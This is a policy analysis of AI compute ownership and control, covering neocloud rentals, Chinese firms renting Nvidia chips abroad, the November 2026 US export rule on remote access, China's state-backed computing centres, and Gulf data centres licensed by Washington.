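The evidence that renting passes capacity to the largest buyers is stronger, at least for big clusters. Microsoft, Meta and Google own more AI chips than almost anybody else, yet they have also been renting them from CoreWeave, Nebius and SpaceX. Nscale, a British neocloud, has committed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Microsoft. It financed one of its sites in Texas with a loan against Microsoft's contract, on almost the same terms as CoreWeave's loan against its contract with Meta.

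The shortage also lets neoclouds choose their customers. CoreWeave told investors in August that it had several customers for each chip it brought online. It said it gave priority to business that was strategically important or offered attractive returns, from both new and long-standing customers. A small customer on an hourly contract has no guaranteed capacity and pays each price rise as soon as it happens, while a lab with a five-year contract has its chips at a price agreed before the shortage.

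The shortage and the rules set by CoreWeave's lenders push capacity towards the largest tenants. Who owns the chips has very little to do with it, since CoreWeave has no AI lab of its own to protect and would presumably rent to anyone who paid enough. Both the shortage and the lenders' rules could change, as SpaceX's November price cuts for small clusters suggest.

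## Chinese firms renting American chips abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best processors to China, so some Chinese AI companies have instead rented them lawfully in Malaysia, Singapore or Japan. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It relies on data centre owners and operators to identify their tenants.

### Why controls on shipping did not cover renting

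The gap comes from the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. The act lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a licence and for which destinations.

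Renting a chip involves none of those movements, because the chip stays where it is. When an engineer in Hangzhou logs in to a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, only code, data and results travel between them. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through grid or cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

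Remote access to controlled technology could count as an export, and Americans who supported certain activities abroad might need a licence. But an ordinary lease on a cluster generally needed no permission, so the US government had a say in who could own the chips but left the choice of customers to the owner.

### Who rented, and how much

Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest Qwen and Doubao language models, respectively, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) described the usual arrangement as a lease on a data centre that a non-Chinese company owned and operated. This reporting relies on unnamed industry sources, so it is better evidence about the companies and their model families than about any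 particular model version.

In December 2025 Tencent, another Chinese technology company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or $80,000 per chip. The Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese customers to use much of Southeast Asia's new capacity, which they had reserved on five- to seven-year contracts.

The case of Kimi K3, a model released by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI in July 2026, is more disputed. It scored nearly as high as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. But remote use was still legal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*), so the second accusation did not in itself describe an offence.

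Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published by The Substrate in May 2026, gives a best guess of about 670,000 H100e, including some capacity reserved but not yet delivered. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated about 1 million. The lower figure would add about 60% to the compute China could otherwise use, which implies a base of about 1.1 million H100e. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of a world total of about 20 million.

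### From the owner's headquarters to the tenant's

The first controls depended mainly on where a chip was going. On 17 November 2023 BIS also began requiring suppliers to get a licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5" (countries under an American arms embargo, including China). Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in another country.

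This headquarters test made the licence requirement depend on who owned the chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to receive advanced Nvidia chips at its own site in Malaysia, but it could rent identical chips from a Malaysian owner without one. That probably explains why the leases often involved non-Chinese owners.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculates that the rule would have limited most countries to about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and renting continued.

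The rules next changed in January 2026, when a new policy allowed companies to apply for licences to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips before they left the country. The buyer also had to check its own customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. This last condition covered customers who rent the chips, but it applied only to chips sold under these licences, so it did not affect a Malaysian owner who had not needed one.

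In the same week, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The act would give BIS clear authority to regulate remote use of controlled items and let it decide which items, countries and customers to cover. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. The current one was still awaiting a Senate vote in mid-November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story. Freshfields thought in July that it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

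The Senate's version of the bill covers "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents bare machines. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, argues that this is too narrow, because a company could also train a model on a managed platform that hides the machines from it. The House's broader version might also cover finished software, which would let BIS restrict foreigners' access to American AI models as well as chips. That is a much larger power than most of the debate has been about.

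On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 headquarters test still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China. It issued the guidance because exporters were unsure how much of the law still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* noted that the guidance also partly reassured "bona fide operators" of data centres.

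By August, BIS's enforcement staff were listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, even though such use was legal. The Commerce Department had already drafted and then shelved rules that would have limited sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In early November, Chinese companies began asking data-centre operators about reserving capacity, fearing that a scandal at Nvidia would lead Washington to tighten the law.

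### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS published its new rule on 16 November without waiting for the Senate, and the rule took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule creates two separate licence requirements.

| | Data centres with Chinese tenants | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
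| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country | Supplying advanced chips, whoever the tenants are |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided the supplier meets reporting duties |

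The first requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the planned use, which in American export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides each application case by case. If a data centre takes on enough Chinese business after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence then. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), also requires companies to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

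The threshold covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones that share resources and balance work between them. Controlled chips count even inside a foreign-made server, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, do not need a licence because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. This exemption should matter a lot to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

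BIS added the five countries because it considers chips more likely to reach unauthorised users there than elsewhere. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies can still bring chips into these countries without a licence if they file monthly reports. The exemption does not remove the first requirement, so an American cloud company with large Chinese tenants may still need a licence. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

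The rule regulates the supply or transfer of a chip according to what the chip will do, not the act of logging in to a computer itself, so BIS could act without the new law. Wiley concluded that the rule considerably narrows the old cloud exemption but does not completely overturn it. BIS's authority is probably stronger over new chips than over those already in place, and Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the details.

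### What the threshold means in chips

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's TPP is

*1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

or about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by this gives roughly 760 chips.

If a chip's score varies by number format, the highest score counts. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The newer GB300 scores highest with 4-bit numbers, performing about 15,000 trillion operations a second.

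| Chip | Calculation | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| GB300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks are enough to exceed the threshold. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, the number of chips needed to exceed it will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

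The threshold, equal to about 760 H100s, is low compared with the needs of a leading lab. Renting that many chips at $2.74 per chip-hour costs about $18 million a year. They could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold.

The rule therefore covers many customers who are nowhere near training a frontier model. It does so because BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can run several copies of a large model. But a low threshold also gives the same officials more licence applications to read.

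### Data centres as checkpoints

The government's main argument, made in a BIS press release (2026), is that a company that cannot buy a chip should not be able to get the same computing power over the internet. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on China, said that China had been exploiting such gaps for years (the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

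A better argument is that owners and operators know who their customers are, while American officials mostly do not. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot learn how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies check and report their customers. Officials would also have fairly few places to check, since Malaysia has 117 data centres of all kinds.

Rented chips are also easier to take back than sold ones. American officials have little practical power over an H200 once it is inside China, but a data centre in Johor can end a lease within hours. It is therefore odd that the United States began licensing sales of H200s to China in the same year that it restricted rentals elsewhere. BIS could reduce the inconsistency by reviewing leases case by case and approving some on strict conditions, much as it does for data centres in the Gulf.

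BIS's ability to enforce the rule is much less certain. Its powers were designed for physical goods, and finding a customer's ultimate parent can be difficult. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Reuters found that an Alibaba subsidiary had also provided financing to Speedmatrix, a connection that a landlord would have missed by checking only the name on the lease.

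On 24 November the United States put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist, along with Megaspeed, a Singapore company linked to it, and five other entities. Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips to China. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that after the listing, Malaysia's government had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven. BIS needs this kind of help to enforce the rule abroad.

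Its main threat against existing services, the loss of future chips, may also work slowly. Developers have kept using older chip generations to train frontier models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. An owner who planned to keep the same hardware until 2029 would have less reason to comply than one who expected to buy more chips soon.

### Lost compute and lost business

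If Chinese companies lost all 670,000 H100e and replaced none of them, their available compute would fall by about 37%, because they would lose 0.6 of every 1.6 units. The real loss should be smaller, because BIS may grant some licences and recommender systems are exempt. It would still be a serious setback for companies that had planned their next models around these leases.

If Chinese firms could no longer rent American chips abroad, some would turn to Chinese chips. Critics of export controls often warn that this helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by bringing them new customers. That warning is reasonable over several years, but Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's system for linking chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's and weaker software support, although Chinese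 hardware was catching up. If Chinese factories can already sell everything they make, new customers will at first raise prices more than output.

Southeast Asia's data-centre industry bears much of the cost. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", though this is one anonymous person's guess. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, was less pessimistic. He said investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects that depend on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

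Other tenants might take some of the space, because the rest of the world is short of chips. But a Malaysian owner now needs an American licence for new advanced chips even if all its customers are Malaysian, while Microsoft or Google can equip a nearby site under the reporting exemption. Over time this would shift ownership of the region's compute towards the American companies that already own most of the world's compute.

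## China's state-backed computing centres

Chinese companies that lose the American chips they rent abroad could in principle turn to publicly funded compute at home. Local governments backed hundreds of computing centres in a building boom in 2023 and 2024, and many of them then stood mostly idle. Yet Chinese AI labs are still short of chips. In December 2026 the founder of the Chinese lab MiniMax gave his company's new model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, as Chi and Xu reported in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026).

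### Local governments, telecom companies and private fleets

Local governments back the most centres, with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. The industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). Probably only a minority of them hold many AI chips. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counted 633 large data centres in 2023 but only about 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the Chinese term for those built for AI.

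Three state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have their own clusters. China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Much of that capacity cannot be running yet. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts. At that ratio, 7 gigawatts would hold 3.3 million H100e, more than the government says the whole country has.

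Private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own computing hardware that runs their apps, trains their models and serves cloud customers. Alibaba also designs chips. All three companies rushed to order Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip in April 2026, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* (2026).

All these owners receive state money, so they are hard to separate. Most Chinese data centres have received some public funding for construction, and AI projects have received more than $100 billion in public funding since 2021, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), another Reuters story. An earlier Reuters review of procurement documents found only 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion) of state investment in 2024, so the two reviews must have counted different things. There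 is no published figure for how the country's chips are split between state and private owners.

### Sending data west for cheap power

In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to build data centres in western regions with cheap electricity and have them serve the crowded cities of the east. In a 2023 plan, five government bodies set a target for the programme's hubs to provide more than 60% of new national capacity by the end of 2025, according to China Services Info.

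Cheap electricity matters less for AI than the planners seem to have assumed. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published by an Australian think tank, gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for solar power in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. For a site the size of Horinger, the difference comes to

*170,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.24 yuan ≈ 357 million yuan a year*

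or about $53 million. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, so the saving is less than 1% of the capital cost each year. An owner could lose far more than that by leaving the chips idle for a few weeks.

Beijing now wants to join the scattered centres into a national computing network that pools their capacity and resells it. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) described the aim as making AI compute as easy to use as a light switch. By September 2026 the government had approved 17 regional nodes and was connecting platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. The network's marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and 200 suppliers, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

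A marketplace can send separate jobs to separate centres, which suits small companies, but it can't easily combine a hundred small centres into one large cluster, because different makers' chips use different software, networking and number formats. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found little public evidence that anyone had trained a single model across several vendors' chips.

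### What the official capacity figures measure

The industry ministry reported 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second. An AI chip performs many more operations per second on shorter numbers, so its EFLOPS figure depends on the length of the numbers used. The original plan's target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025 was based on 32-bit arithmetic and covered all kinds of computing, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

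The ministry usually reports AI capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that basis China had

*2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 million H100e*

If the ministry had used 8-bit arithmetic instead, the same figure would equal only 1.1 million. Either way, the figure measures the peak speed of all installed chips, including idle ones.

Growth may already be slowing. A government speech cited by a ChinaTalk reader put capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If the definitions match, capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 and then grew 37% in the first half of 2026. The new five-year plan calls for 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, which requires only about 40% growth a year. World capacity has recently grown at least 2.6-fold a year, so China's share would shrink sharply if both rates lasted. But officials may expect to beat the target.

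### Why so many centres stood idle

TechRadar reported that companies and governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects during the boom and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Four people told Reuters in July 2025 that the centres used about 20–30% of their capacity. TechRadar also reported that up to 80% was idle, a figure it took from MIT Technology Review, which had taken it from Chinese publications. The two figures are consistent but may have the same origin, and no official survey of AI chips confirms either.

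Private owners waste capacity too. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) reports that a state research centre found organisations used less than 5% of the ordinary processors in privately held servers. That figure excludes AI chips, which owners have more reason to keep in use because they cost much more.

The main cause of the AI glut was probably the incentives of the local officials who approved the projects. They wanted investment that would raise their region's output and their own standing. The Strategist gives the example of Shaanxi, which was not one of the plan's hubs but built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Developers collected subsidies and expected governments and state companies to buy the capacity. A neocloud like CoreWeave usually has to show its lenders a signed customer contract before it can borrow, a requirement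 that would have stopped many of these projects.

The centres' developers also bought chips without matching them to any particular user's needs. Some centres mixed Nvidia and Huawei chips, and few could offer the thousands of identical, closely linked chips that a large training run needs.

Location made things worse, because remote sites lacked fast data links, skilled staff and nearby customers. Beijing aimed to keep delays to 20 milliseconds or less by 2025, but many centres in western China missed this target. Even in a straight line, light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Xinjiang to Shanghai. Such delays matter for financial trading, but much less for training AI models or for a chatbot whose users wait several seconds for an answer. For AI, poor transmission capacity and the cost of moving data were probably bigger problems.

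### What Beijing did about the glut

In early 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, began assessing the whole sector. It tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. It also wanted developers to have a purchase agreement for the compute and to meet a minimum rate of use, much as a private lender might. The Strategist reports a national standard of at least 60% use and a ban on new large centres in cities where use of existing ones is below 50%. Xi Jinping asked party officials whether every province had to develop AI and computing power.

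Local governments cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Despite the limits, local governments are still using subsidies and special bonds to build AI centres, which they hope will replace the slumping property market, according to a September commentary in Caixin, *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026).

The national marketplace is Beijing's main way of selling surplus computing capacity. It is now open, but officials planned to finish standardised connections only by 2028. The published numbers of users and suppliers don't show how many idle chips it has brought into use.

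In 2023, local governments also began issuing compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for AI development. The vouchers continue, but Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than many cities in western China, so the subsidy draws customers to places that already have plenty of them.

In autumn 2025 regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel purchases of them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters' sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists it as in force with no end date, but the entry was last updated in November 2025. The order may still apply, and nobody has published how strictly officials enforce it.

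Local governments began cutting electricity bills by up to half for centres that use Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's older Ascend 910C uses about three times as much energy as Nvidia's GB300 to produce the same text. Even at half price, electricity for the 910C would therefore cost about 50% more than full-price electricity for the GB300.

### Whose chips trained the leading models

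| Model | Developer | Chips used in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing4 | China Telecom (state) | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C | Developer's technical report |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan (private) | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Developer's account, which Cunningham finds plausible |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek (private) | Huawei for at least some stages; unclear for the main run | Company statements and a leaked transcript |
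| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (private) | Probably Nvidia | American accusations and industry reporting |
| Qwen and Doubao | Alibaba and ByteDance (private) | Nvidia, in Southeast Asia | Unnamed industry sources |

The best Chinese models come from private companies. Assessments cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) put these models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models by mid-2026.

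State ownership has still helped China Telecom's lab get more compute. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes how the lab trained an early model on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved to the company's Shanghai centre and up to about 8,000 Huawei chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that the lab trained its newest model, Xing4, on 8,192 of Huawei's stronger Ascend 910C chips. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, those chips equal about 6,300 H100e. Meituan, a food-delivery company, probably used more for LongCat-2.0, about 17,000 H100e.

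Meituan and China Telecom both trained on Chinese chips, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with Moonshot. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for Meituan's LongCat needed about 10²⁵ operations and took around 33 days. In independent tests, LongCat performed close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well below the best models. A private owner using Chinese chips was therefore also behind, which suggests that the chips matter more than who owns them.

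The evidence on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4 is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips, while a Trump administration official said it had used Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both could be right, because "training" can mean the long first run or the later refinement, which takes less compute. Cunningham judges that the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly received could handle its users' requests and much of the refinement, but finds no proof that they were used for the first run. A team including Huawei has since refined the largest V4 model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

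### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk counted the chips available to Chinese companies in April 2026.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

These add up to about 2.8 million H100e, roughly 14% of the world's compute. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently got almost the same total by starting from the compute Chinese models require. This gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk expects it to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

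Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the world's compute. The government's figure for the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 1.6 million, which is surprisingly close. Measuring in H100e also understates the usefulness of some chips. China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because their arithmetic is slow, but their fast memory makes them good at running trained models.

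Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI started with indictments and press reports covering almost 300,000 H100e, discounted allegations that might be false, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but thought anything from 10% to 80% possible. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

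Epoch AI also estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how much each one sells, arriving at about 700,000. It then combined the two distributions. The first method depends heavily on two cases, which make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Employees of the server maker Supermicro are accused of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Washington blacklisted in November, has tens of thousands of chips that reporters could not account for, though it denies wrongdoing.

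Customs records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Export controls or state ownership?

The United States has acquired roughly seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Waste in state-backed centres cannot explain most of that gap. Even if every chip in China had been busy only 25% of the time, raising that to Beijing's 60% standard would multiply the compute in use by only 2.4. Many Chinese chips, including those owned by the big companies, were surely busy more than 25% of the time already.

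Export controls explain more, because they keep Chinese factories from buying the best lithography machines and limit their supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei has also relied on stockpiled foreign parts that are running out. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for a training run the size of Kimi K3's, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could in theory finish it in five days.

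The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the export controls on chips, considered what would happen if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would equal about 3 million H100e and more than double the stock inside China. The scenario assumes that Chinese companies could pay for the chips and that Beijing would allow the imports. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 in 2025 after Washington had allowed sales again, so some of the shortage now results from China's own policy.

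China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they could not match American spending even if they could buy Nvidia's chips without restriction. Public funding makes up part of the spending gap, but much of it went to computing centres those firms didn't want to use.

### Who can inspect or stop the work

The industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it had coordinated the monitoring of computing power nationwide. Its platform has collected billions of monitoring records. Officials say the purpose is to find and schedule capacity. The records might show that a large job was running, but not which model it involved.

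The central government has the most direct control over the telecom companies. It appoints their leaders, so it could demand a cluster's logs or halt a training run without relying on a contract. With privately owned clusters, it would need legal powers or informal pressure. It used informal pressure in 2025, when it discouraged the big technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security.

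Regulators can also stop construction. After the domestic-chip order, they halted a private company's project in the north-west because it had taken state money and planned to use Nvidia chips. None of this is evidence of how quickly they would stop a model that seemed dangerous. The ministry that monitors compute is also responsible for expanding it, and a local official who shut down a large job would leave chips idle at a centre that Beijing expects to be at least 60% busy.

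Outsiders can verify very little about these centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI inferred that buildings at Horinger were operating because satellite images showed cooling fans turning and, at one building, parked cars. It then estimated the number of chips partly from a reported rack-occupancy rate of 76% for the surrounding area.

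## Gulf state-backed data centres under American licence

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia also spend state money on compute, but unlike China they can buy Nvidia's best chips, on terms that Washington sets. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the country's main AI company, G42, which the Emirati sovereign fund Mubadala backs. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) created the kingdom's main AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Both are companies rather than ministries, as Epoch AI found of most "sovereign AI" projects, though the distinction may matter little given who owns them.

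### Who owns, runs and rents the sites

During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the official Emirati announcement *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). OODA Loop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* reports that G42 is also paying for the buildings.

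The partners did not announce who owns the land, the power supply or the chips. The Emirati state or its companies presumably provide the land and power. The chips could belong to G42 or to Oracle, since both may import them. The US government would have more control over chips that Oracle owned, because Oracle is an American company.

OpenAI is probably a tenant as well as an operator. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* to make ChatGPT available across the country and suggested that the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has talked about connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to leading models. Both descriptions fit inference better than training, but no public information rules out training.

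Humain is more like an ordinary landlord. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest plan are for an unnamed American customer. Humain is also developing a 500-megawatt site with xAI. Aramco, the state oil company, has helped PIF with the cost. It has a 49% stake in Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

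Humain's way of finding tenants resembles the American clouds' deals with AI labs. The company plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more, and its chief executive said it will invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country.

### Announced and operating capacity

Very little of the planned capacity is running yet. Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and G42 and its partners have promised the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. In mid-November, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release from IT Business Net, still described this first phase as only "supposed to be live this year".

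| | Announced | Operating |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | 476 MW in data centres of all kinds |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain alone: 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 | 467 MW in data centres of all kinds (early 2026) |

The 476-megawatt figure, from the Emirati newspaper البيان (2026), narrowly makes the UAE the largest market in the Gulf. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gives the Saudi figures. Both totals include ordinary data centres that store files and run websites, so the AI capacity is smaller. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have more than ten times the UAE's current total capacity.

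Humain had systems with AMD's MI355X chips serving customers by August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), a company announcement that does not give the systems' size. The 84-megawatt plan, with about 27,000 Nvidia chips, was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, but the large deployments will not begin until mid-2027.

### What Washington approved

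The first large approvals came on 19 November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Business Recorder valued at about $1 billion. A GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each company could buy

*35,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 88,000 H100e*

or less than half a percent of the world's compute at the time. With servers and cooling, these chips might draw 70 to 90 megawatts. G42 could not have filled even the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE with them. On the same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allowance.

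In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the UAE much better terms. The new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into a group that gets easier access to many controlled goods. For advanced AI chips, BIS kept the licence requirement but exempted a list of approved recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
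- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Anyone else can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati technology investor. Saudi Arabia has no such status, so Humain still needs licences.

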